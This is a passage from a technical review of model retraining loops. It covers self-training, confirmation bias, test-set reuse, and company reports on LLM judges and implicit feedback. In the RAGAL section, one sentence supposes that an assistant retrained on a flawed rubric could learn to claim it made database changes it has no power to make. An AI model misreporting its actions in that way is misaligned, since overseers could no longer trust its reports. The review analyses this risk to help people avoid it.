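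The agent's model scored slightly worse than the clean-data model on noisy examples and better on clean ones. This is evidence against Atreja and colleagues' suggestion that the agent's model did better because exposure to fixable noise made it more robust.

### Models that train on their own mistakes

The naive baseline learned partly from its own uncorrected answers. Researchers have studied this practice, called self-training, for decades. A model labels new data, and the next version trains on these pseudo-labels. Many pseudo-labels are right, but the wrong ones repeat the model's existing mistakes. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the term confirmation bias for a model's overfitting to its own incorrect labels.

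Suppose a model misclassifies a translation request as "change language" with 60 per cent confidence. The pseudo-label records only the top intent, so training pushes that confidence towards 100 per cent. In the next round, the model makes the same mistake with high confidence.

The usual defence is to keep only confident predictions. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes methods that use a single fixed confidence threshold, a separate threshold for each class, or a threshold that adapts during training. None of these methods removes the model's confident mistakes.

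Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested self-training on hate speech classification. They trained BERT on one dataset and then adapted it to another without using the second dataset's human labels, for all six ordered pairs of three datasets. BERT labelled the new posts itself, kept labels with at least 85 per cent confidence, and retrained for up to six rounds. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score fell from 0.672 to 0.647. It fell for three pairs, rose for one, and stayed the same for the other two because no post reached the required confidence.

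In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model that reads text and images answered the same question about each product seven times, and the majority answer became the label if enough of the answers agreed. Retraining on these labels reduced accuracy. The paper suggests that the seven answers were too similar, so their agreement reflected the model's biases more than the truth.

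Longer training can make the problem worse, because the model has more time to memorise its wrong labels. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compares 3, 10 and 50 passes over the data between labelling rounds. In one test of labelling which words a speaker stresses, the F1 of the pseudo-labels fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 with 50 passes. Ten passes gave the most reliable results.

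### When predicted labels help

Retraining on predicted labels can also raise accuracy, if the original labels are bad enough. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, study models that first train on partly wrong labels and then retrain on their own predictions for the same examples. When the wrong labels are random, a model can't easily find a pattern in them, so it learns the pattern in the right labels instead. Its predictions may then be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

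Das and colleagues prove this for two classes that a straight boundary can separate. Each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Leaving out the terms for how the data are spread and how far apart the classes lie, the number of training examples must be at least of the order of

[d / (1 − 2p)²] × log[d / (1 − 2p)²],

where d is the number of input features. If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, 1/(1 − 2p)² is 25, so the model needs at least 25 times as many examples as it would with perfect labels. The proof covers only values of p close to one half. In a simulation with 40 per cent wrong labels, retraining raised accuracy from 89 to 97.7 per cent when the classes were far apart. When they were closer together, it stayed at 68 per cent.

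The method works better if the model retrains only on examples where its prediction matches the given label. Let g be the share of given labels that are right, q the share of predictions that are right, and C the number of classes. If the two kinds of error are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the share of right labels among the matches is

gq / [gq + (1 − g)(1 − q)/(C − 1)].

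Das and colleagues tested this with a small BERT model on news stories in four categories. They replaced labels at random to protect privacy, which in one setting left only 35 per cent of the labels correct. A model trained on these labels still reached 69 per cent accuracy. The formula predicts that 31 per cent of the examples will match, close to the actual 32 per cent, and that 79 per cent of the matches will have correct labels. Retraining on all the predictions raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent, and retraining on the matches alone raised it to 81.0 per cent, using less than a third of the data.

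Das and colleagues discard examples where the prediction and the label differ, on the assumption that the label is probably wrong. A loop built on exact match counts matches as passes and mismatches as failures. Atreja and colleagues' agent trains on those failures because it assumes the model is probably wrong.

The right choice depends on whether the labels or the model is more accurate. Most failures of a weak model are real mistakes, but wrong labels account for a growing share of failures as the model improves.

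The formula for the matches assumes that errors are independent. Annotators who misunderstand an intent may repeatedly mislabel the same kind of request, and a model that learns this pattern will match the wrong labels. Das and colleagues report that their method also helps with real human annotation errors, so it tolerates some departure from random noise, but they say their theory does not yet cover non-uniform noise.

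Repeating the process eventually does harm even when the first rounds help. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses a linear model with more parameters than training examples. The first version learns from noisy data, and each later version learns only from the predictions of the one before. Every round removes some of the original noise but also some of what the model had correctly learned. Total error first falls and then rises, so there is a best round at which to stop.

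In their simplest case, the correct pattern lies along one direction in the data, whose variance is s times that of the others. With two parameters per example, the share of the pattern that survives after t rounds of retraining is

[s / (s + 1)]^(t + 1),

while the squared error from the original noise halves each round. With s = 25, three rounds leave an eighth of that error and 85 per cent of the pattern. After ten rounds, the noise is almost gone, but so is a third of the pattern. A weak pattern disappears much sooner, which suggests that a rare intent would suffer before a common one, although the theory does not model intents.

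### Labels from a stronger model

Labels from a different model add outside information that self-training lacks. When Shubeli and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to label the new posts and trained BERT on its confident labels, BERT's average score rose from 0.672 to 0.861. Llama scored 0.874. Using Llama only to select which of BERT's own labels to keep raised BERT's score to 0.778, so filtering achieved a little over half of the gain from replacing the labels with Llama's.

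Compared with the human labels, Llama's confident labels were wrong 7 per cent of the time on one dataset, 24 per cent on another and 35 per cent on the third, where almost all the errors were harmless posts marked as hateful. BERT still improved on all three. Even OLMo 1B, a much weaker labeller whose confident labels were wrong 41 per cent of the time, raised BERT's average to 0.766.

These results don't show that an intent classifier could tolerate 41 per cent wrong labels. BERT had much room to improve because it had trained on a different dataset and started from a low score. The score also measures only how posts rank. If a labeller marks too many posts as hateful, the ranking can stay good while the yes-or-no answers get worse. A deployed intent classifier usually has to give a single answer, so all such errors matter.

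Llama's labels helped most when human labels were scarce. Adding them to 200 human labels raised BERT's score from 0.765 to 0.865, but adding them to 2,000 raised it only from 0.891 to 0.899. OLMo 1B's labels gave a small gain at 200 human labels and a tiny loss at 2,000. A weak judge can help a team that has very few human labels, but it soon stops being useful as the number of human labels grows.

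People can also find a labeller's errors faster by checking posts on which two models disagree. Llama's label was wrong for 40 per cent of posts chosen because BERT and Llama disagreed, compared with 26 per cent of randomly chosen posts. But correcting these posts did not consistently produce a better model than correcting random ones, so the errors found this way were apparently not always the ones that mattered most for training.

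Keeping some correct labels in every training batch also reduces confirmation bias, according to *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. For a retraining loop, this means mixing human-checked examples into the data each time. Atreja and colleagues' system repeats old training examples, which can serve this purpose only if their labels were correct.

### Why scores rise on a reused test

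When a retraining loop tests many versions of a model on the same examples, the best score can rise even if no version is better than the first. Each score depends on both the version's true accuracy and luck on those particular examples, so choosing the highest score favours lucky versions.

Suppose a team trains ten equally accurate versions and tests them on n examples. For any two versions, let d be the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right. If the scores vary roughly normally, the winner will on average look better than it is by about

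1.54 × √[d / (2n)].

With a d of 10 per cent, that is 1.6 percentage points for 450 examples and 3.4 points for 100. The factor 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten standard normal values, and it grows only slowly as the number of versions increases.

This affects AdaptFT-Bench as well. Atreja and colleagues say the agent's curve never falls "by construction", because the system keeps the old model whenever a new one scores worse. This guarantee holds only if the system compares models using the same test scores that the paper reports. The agent could try up to six new versions after the first. On HumanEval, where 30 per cent of the logs is about 190 examples, luck alone could produce an apparent rise of about two points if any two versions differ on a tenth of the examples. The reported rise was 1.3 points. The 5.3-point rise on GSM8K with Qwen is too large for luck alone to explain.

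The problem can become much worse when each version depends on the results of the last. For k models chosen in advance and tested on n examples, the worst error in measured accuracy grows roughly with √(log k / n). The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the guarantee is exponentially worse in k if the tester adapts to earlier scores, and becomes meaningless once k reaches n. With 1,000 examples and 100 models, √(log k / n) is about 0.07, while √(k / n), which applies to the adaptive case, is about 0.32.

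Reused test sets have been more reliable in practice than this theory suggests. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), researchers built new test sets for the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after the originals had been heavily reused for years. Scores fell on the new tests, but models that had done better on the old ones still did better, and there was little or no sign of overfitting from reuse. The paper's explanation is that models make similar mistakes, which makes it less likely that one outscores another by chance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that having many classes also limits this overfitting, which should help a classifier with 150 intents.

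Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, used 36,000 models to measure how much choosing settings on the test set inflates accuracy. In each run they trained 30 versions with different settings, then compared the version that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small text tasks and by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. When they chose every model this way, the rankings barely changed, because all the scores rose by similar amounts.

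The rankings were less stable when only one model had this advantage. In that comparison, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. A retraining team can easily make the same unfair comparison by choosing the best of several new versions on a test set and then comparing its score with the deployed model's score from a single try.

Fregonara and colleagues also warn that their versions came from random search, in which earlier results don't guide later attempts. More adaptive methods could inflate scores further. An agent that reads the remaining failures and writes training examples to match them is about as adaptive as a search can be. The agent also works with hundreds of examples, whereas ImageNet's test set has 50,000.

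### Testing on fresh examples

The safest remedy is to test the chosen model once on examples that were not used to choose it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that collecting a fresh set after each such choice was for a long time the only known safe approach. It argues that cross-validation, which rotates the same data between training and testing, would not have prevented the overfitting in its experiment. The paper proposes a reusable test set that reveals only limited information about each result. That limit would not suit an agent that needs to read every failure, but the method could protect a separate final test.

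Fresh sets cost labels. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of examples for T rounds as

T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured accuracy and δ is the chance that any round exceeds it. For ten rounds, an error of five points and a δ of 5 per cent, a team needs about 1,200 examples per round, or 12,000 in all. This bound holds for any accuracy. If the accuracy is near 90 per cent, an ordinary normal approximation gives about 280 per round.

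The test set's labels remain useful after the test. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one to a validation set after each round. This is fairly easy with a deployed system because new requests arrive every day. The team can draw a random sample of recent traffic, have people label it, test the final candidate on it once, and then use it to develop the next version.

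A fresh test set also reveals changes in the data that a reused split hides. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on Llama's labels and 2,000 human labels. On one dataset, it beat Llama by about seven points when tested on posts split from the same collection as the adaptation data. On that dataset's official test set, a version trained in this way scored 8 to 11 points below Llama. Posts with certain hashtags are labeled hateful at different rates in the official test set than in the split, so shortcuts that worked on the split may have failed there.

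But if an LLM judge labels the fresh sample, a model that has learned to repeat the judge's mistakes will still score well on it.

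## Reports from organisations that run automatic judges

Organisations whose live traffic has no reference labels rely on LLM judges, labels stored from earlier runs, a larger model's answers or user behaviour. Their reports describe serious weaknesses in all of these, and one team trusted the human labels least of all.

Such reports can prove that a fault occurs and show how people found it, but not how common it is, because organisations choose what to publish and a team that never checked its judge won't know of any faults to report. They are even weaker evidence that judging helps, because few include a comparison group and none of the live experiments below compares the same system with and without its judge.

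### A rubric that contradicted the system's job

Mușetoiu (2026), in *RAGAL*, describes an assistant for the technical help desk of a Romanian government agency that finances rural development. The assistant searches 15,073 resolved support tickets, answers questions and drafts database corrections, which a technician reviews and runs. The tickets contain personal data and may not leave the building, so the agency ran its LLM judge on its own hardware, where each verdict took about nine minutes. The reference answers were the resolutions staff had recorded for closed tickets.

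Under its first rubric, or written marking instructions, the judge compared the assistant's answer with what the human operator had done. Operators carry out corrections, but the assistant may only propose them. The judge counted this difference as a fault and reported hallucinations, or invented content, in 60 per cent of the answers. People found the mistake by reading 20 verdicts, and the team rewrote the rubric and started again. If the team had retrained the assistant on the first verdicts, the assistant might have learned to claim that it had made changes it has no power to make.

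The second rubric removed the false alarms but caused smaller problems. Most answers received the middle grade, and a field meant to flag gaps in the document collection was positive every time. People checked the first 21 new verdicts and found about 76 per cent of them sound. In one of the others, the judge had failed an answer that reproduced the real resolution almost word for word, as it had under the first rubric. The extreme grades were the least reliable. People overturned three of the five verdicts of complete disagreement with the real resolution.

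The agency now uses average scores to guide its priorities, but a person must confirm any single verdict before anyone uses it to edit the document collection. This protects against random errors but not against a bad rubric. The 60 per cent figure was an average of verdicts that shared the same fault. The rule is therefore safe only if people also read a sample of verdicts each time the rubric changes.

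The judge helped the team find a real defect. It often flagged answers for lacking the correction script, which led the team to discover that its index split tickets into short pieces. In 73 per cent of the 1,362 tickets with scripts, the script and the problem description were in different pieces. The team then gave the assistant whole tickets and repeated the questions from 27 of them. The answers now contained 83 per cent of the key database names in the real resolutions, up from 46 per cent.

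The team measured this gain by exact string matching. The judge's average grade for the same answers fell slightly, from 4.63 to 4.41 out of 5, a change that could be due to chance. For a fixed string such as a table name, exact matching was the better scorer. The gain will probably be smaller on new tickets, because in 95 per cent of the judged sample the assistant had retrieved the very ticket it was being asked about and could copy the answer.

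Even a correct verdict doesn't always call for retraining. For weeks, the agency's server cut off the start of long prompts, which included the instruction to answer in Romanian. The team blamed the small model for the resulting errors until it traced them to one server setting, and correcting that setting removed them. An accurate judge would have marked those answers wrong, and an automated loop might have retrained the model to make up for the bad setting.

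### Stored labels that no longer match

PayPal collects its engineers' sessions with AI coding assistants to train its own model. Before a session enters the training data, an automatic system decides whether it is coding work, whether it belongs to the company's own field, and what kind of work it is. Previously, simple rules decided the clear cases and LLM judges decided the rest, and the company stored the labels. The collection has grown to about 148,000 records.

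In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two new LLM judges independently relabel 500 sessions using the old list of 14 categories. The judges agreed on 376 sessions, but their shared label matched the stored one on only 101 of those (26.9 per cent). Weng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to drift in the models, prompts and categories over time.

Most of the stored labels disagree with current judges, but the comparison can't show which labels are right, because no person labelled the sessions and two judges may make the same errors. Weng and colleagues also don't report how accurate the stored labels were when they were new, so some may have been wrong from the start.

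Relabelling the whole collection with a leading language model would have cost about $1,000 and taken 73 hours. PayPal therefore trained a smaller judge that costs about 1 per cent as much to run, which makes frequent relabelling affordable. Its accuracy is less certain because it was trained on one LLM judge's labels and tested against the same judge's labels for 200 sessions. The larger of its two versions matched those labels in 92.5 per cent of sessions on the company's field and 69.5 per cent on the kind of work. The test set included only sessions whose category the LLM judge had confirmed, so it probably contained too few difficult cases.

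The new judge also has to choose among eight kinds of work, with no option for "other". In the sample of 500, a current LLM judge placed 36.4 per cent of the sessions in old categories that the new list leaves out, so the new judge must give those sessions a label that doesn't fit. Changing the list again would require more training, since an earlier version trained only on the two yes-or-no questions scored 14 per cent on an eight-way test, close to the 12.5 per cent expected by chance.

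### Weekly human checks at Netflix

Netflix tries to catch drift before it accumulates. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes short messages that tell members why the service recommends a title. Three LLM judges each check one required criterion. If a message fails, a language model rewrites it using the judge's stated reason. The system drops the message after three failed rewrites.

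A judge can do harm even when its verdict is right, because the reason it gives becomes an instruction. Kong and colleagues therefore tuned the judges' rubrics on human explanations of each failure as well as on human verdicts. On one criterion, tuning on verdicts alone brought almost no improvement, while adding the explanations helped the judge catch more bad messages. The loop of Atreja and colleagues has the same risk, since an LLM judge may write the corrected answer used for training.

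In each week of a live experiment, at least three people rated each of about 300 messages, and their majority verdict became the reference. The sample included messages that had passed at once, passed after a rewrite or failed for good, with extra weight on new titles. Kong and colleagues scored the judges and the individual raters against the majority, and required that

judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

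Suppose three raters catch 95, 90 and 80 per cent of the bad messages. Their average is 88.3 and the standard deviation is 7.6, so a judge that catches 74 per cent triggers no alarm. The limit loosens when the messages are hard to rate, which is sensible, but also when one rater is careless. A team that uses this rule should add a fixed minimum.

An alarm would start a new round of tuning, and a person would have to approve the new rubric before it went live. No alarm occurred during the five-week experiment, so this procedure has not been tested on live traffic. The human reviews still found problems that the agreement scores did not reveal. Some messages compared comedy specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every criterion but were confusing. The raters and the judges followed the same guidelines, so they could agree perfectly even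 when a message had a fault that the guidelines did not cover. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines and tune the judges again.

The experiment covered tens of millions of members. Viewing of unfamiliar titles rose by 0.2 per cent, and sessions in which a member found something to play rose by 0.3 per cent. But the control group saw no messages, so these figures measure the effect of showing messages rather than the effect of judging them. To isolate the judges' effect, Netflix would have needed a group that saw unjudged messages, including some bad ones.

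### Filters between prediction and retraining

*AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (Macalaba and Solatorio, 2026) describes an entity recogniser used at the World Bank to find the names of datasets in research papers. It was built from GLiNER, the predecessor of GLiNER2. An LLM judge reads each name the recogniser predicts and keeps or removes it. The predictions it keeps join hand-labelled and synthetic examples in the training data.

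Macalaba and Solatorio credit the filter with a critical role in removing false positives. The retrained model reached a precision of 0.99 to 1.00 and a recall of 0.81 to 0.93 on three collections of documents. However, the paper gives no scores for a model trained without the filter, and it doesn't compare the filter's decisions with those of human annotators. The published scores therefore show that the whole method works well, but not how much the filter contributed. The paper refers readers to the project's online repository for further tests.

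The filter can remove names but not add them, so any dataset that the first model misses stays unmarked in the training data. One would expect such a filter to produce high precision with lower recall, although other causes could produce the same pattern. The scoring was also lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it shared more than half of its words with the reference. "Demographic and Health Survey" would match "Somalia Demographic and Health Survey", since they share four of five words, but a user would not know from the shorter name which country the data came from.

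The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese shopping app Taobao, describes LLM judges that help select training data from a model's own outputs. Tuning the judges on human verdicts raised their agreement with people from 56.8 to 89.8 per cent for explanations of recommendations, and from 67.8 to 76.9 per cent for descriptions of a shopper's interests.

The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that the untuned judge caught only about 12 per cent of the bad descriptions and the tuned judge about 61 per cent. People would still have rejected a fifth of the descriptions that the tuned judge accepted, and a filter of this quality would pass those errors on to the next model. Taobao also has experts recheck the judges at major updates, because products, shoppers' habits and the company's standards keep changing.

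### Noisy human labels at DoorDash

The food-delivery company DoorDash found that it couldn't rely on its human labels. Miao and Song (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a search engine for requests such as "healthy cheap tacos". Contractors rated how well each restaurant fitted a request, on a scale of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A model trained on their ratings scored 0.56 at ranking relevant restaurants above irrelevant ones in held-out data, barely better than guessing.

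To find out why, the team had OpenAI's o3-mini judge the same pairs of requests and restaurants. Product managers and colleagues from other departments then reviewed 35 cases and decided the human rating was wrong in 19. Four examples show how they settled disagreements.

| Request | What the restaurant offers | Human rating | LLM judge | Team's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baked wings | oven-roasted chicken wings | 0.5 | relevant | 1.0 |
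| healthy cheap tacos | several affordable vegetable tacos | 0 | relevant | 1.0 |
| fast healthy wings | only cauliflower wings | 1.0 | not relevant | 0.0 |
| baked salmon | salmon, but not baked | 1.0 | not relevant | 0.8 |

The LLM judge was right in the first three cases, and the human rating was closer in the fourth. In another case, the judge rejected a café that offered vanilla milk to someone searching for vanilla coffee. Miao and Song agree with the judge in the text of their report, but their table records a final rating of 1.0.

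The 19 errors in 35 cases can't be taken as the error rate for all the human labels, because Miao and Song don't state how the team chose the cases. If the team picked disagreements, errors would be much more common among them than in the full set. In a comparison of 6,824 ratings, more than 30 per cent in every category except "clearly relevant" did not match. The low score of 0.56 also has more than one possible explanation, since the held-out ratings were presumably as noisy as the training ratings and even a good model would have scored badly against them. Miao and Song don't report retraining the model on corrected labels, which would have tested their diagnosis.

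The team concluded that the problem lay more with the rating scale than with the raters. It replaced the single rating with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant serves tacos and whether it has items under $12. People answered these questions for a set of examples, settled their disagreements, and used the agreed answers to calibrate the LLM judge. Miao and Song report that disagreement between the judge and people then fell considerably, but they give no figure.

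Calibration also revealed faults in the judge. For "tacos under $20", it accepted a restaurant with one taco at $12 and twenty main dishes at $25, because the judge had no prices for individual items. It also rejected restaurants rated 4.69 when the rule required 4.7, although the app rounds the rating and shows customers 4.7. The team corrected both faults by giving the judge better information.

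Combining several questions into one score had also misled the team. Results for "gluten free fast spicy affordable" met the dietary requirement but were slow to arrive. The poor overall score counted against dietary searches, so engineers began looking for a dietary fault that did not exist. A retraining team could similarly build examples for the wrong weakness.

### A larger model's answers as the standard

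NVIDIA concedes in its notes on the distillation design that using a large model's logged responses as the only reference may go against common wisdom, but maintains that it can work. The design is attractive because small models are cheaper to run. NVIDIA reports that switching to the small model in the tool-calling demonstration cut running costs by over 98 per cent. It now marks the design as deprecated on its catalogue page, *Build Continuous Refining AI Agents with Data Flywheels*, though this alone does not show that the method failed.

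Scoring a small model against a large model's answers counts the large model's errors as correct. Suppose the large model is right on 90 per cent of requests and the small model gives the same answer on 98 per cent. The small model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 88 to 92 per cent, depending on which model is right when they differ. A perfect small model would score only 90 per cent. The method can show that a cheaper model is a close substitute for the large one, but not that it is better.

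Shukla and colleagues built a question router for NVIDIA's staff and used an LLM judge to check it. The judge flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong component. According to ZenML, which keeps a database of such projects, subject-matter experts confirmed only 32. The other 108 flags, or 77 per cent, were wrong, yet Shukla and colleagues give 77 per cent as the rate at which the judge detected routing errors. If the team had retrained on every flag, it would have added more than three false corrections for each real one.

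The team combined the 32 corrections with 729 other records to train and test a smaller router. It had also collected exactly 729 thumbs-up ratings, so it apparently treated the old router's choice as correct whenever a user liked the answer. With such labels, the old router is automatically right in 729 of 761 cases, or 96 per cent, which is the accuracy the paper reports for it.

The new router has 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and responds in 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. It too scored 96 per cent, on a test set of about 274 records, but a small model that copied all of the old router's choices, including its mistakes, would have scored about the same. Shukla and colleagues show that the new router correctly handles the question about vacation days in Canada. They give no separate score for the other corrected cases, so the 96 per cent doesn't show whether retraining fixed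 the routing errors.

### Users who rephrase, interrupt or give up

When a voice assistant gives the wrong result, users often rephrase the request or interrupt the reply, which provides another signal that needs no labelling. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, used this signal to correct errors in Amazon's Alexa.

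Their system grouped requests into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next. A session counted as a failure if the user ended it by interrupting, for example with "stop", or gave up after an error message. Every other session counted as a success. From three months of sessions, the system estimated how often each request led to another and how often each ended well. It considered replacing request A with request B if

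P(reaching B from A) × P(success after B) > P(success after A).

Suppose "play maj and dragons" succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and half of the users who say it then say "play imagine dragons", which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, far above 0.10, so Alexa could replace the first request with the second before interpreting it. This corrects the request without changing the underlying models. In live experiments with a comparison group, this method reduced the rate of defective interactions by more than 30 per cent.

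In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (2020), Park, Li and colleagues came closer to retraining an intent classifier by turning signals from live traffic into new training labels for Alexa's language understanding in ten subject areas. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) describes a later version of the rewriting system, which ran in six languages and reduced defects by up to 31 per cent in nearly six weeks of live testing. Both versions of the rewriting system used another model to recognise defective interactions, so the reported gains may partly depend on that model's errors.

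User behaviour is also easy to misread. For *Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning for Natural Language Understanding by Optimizing Diversity* (2019), annotators checked 9,100 pairs of requests selected by the time between them and found that only about a third were real rephrasings. If a program treated every second request as a correction, most of its new labels would be wrong. Interruptions can be even less reliable. *Duplex Conversation* (2022) describes a telephone-style dialogue system in which only 11 per cent of the interruptions detected by a simple rule were real. The rest included background noise, echoes of the system's own voice and listeners' murmurs. Alexa's signal was probably cleaner, because it relied on recognised commands such as "stop".

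The greater weakness is that failures go uncounted when users don't complain. Ponnusamy and colleagues define success as the absence of failure, so a user who hears the wrong song and lets it play counts as satisfied. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests go wrong and 40 of those users complain. The measured success rate is 96 per cent, while the true rate is 90. If half of the 40 later stop complaining because it never helps, the measured rate rises to 98 per cent though the system hasn't improved. Worse, the system may learn from the unreported failures as if they were examples of what users wanted.

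Asking users for ratings rarely fills this gap. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) reports that users of a commercial search system rated fewer than one in 100,000 answers. Shukla and colleagues conclude that repeated questions can't replace direct feedback. An entity recogniser that processes stored documents may receive neither repeated questions nor direct feedback, because nobody is waiting for its answer.
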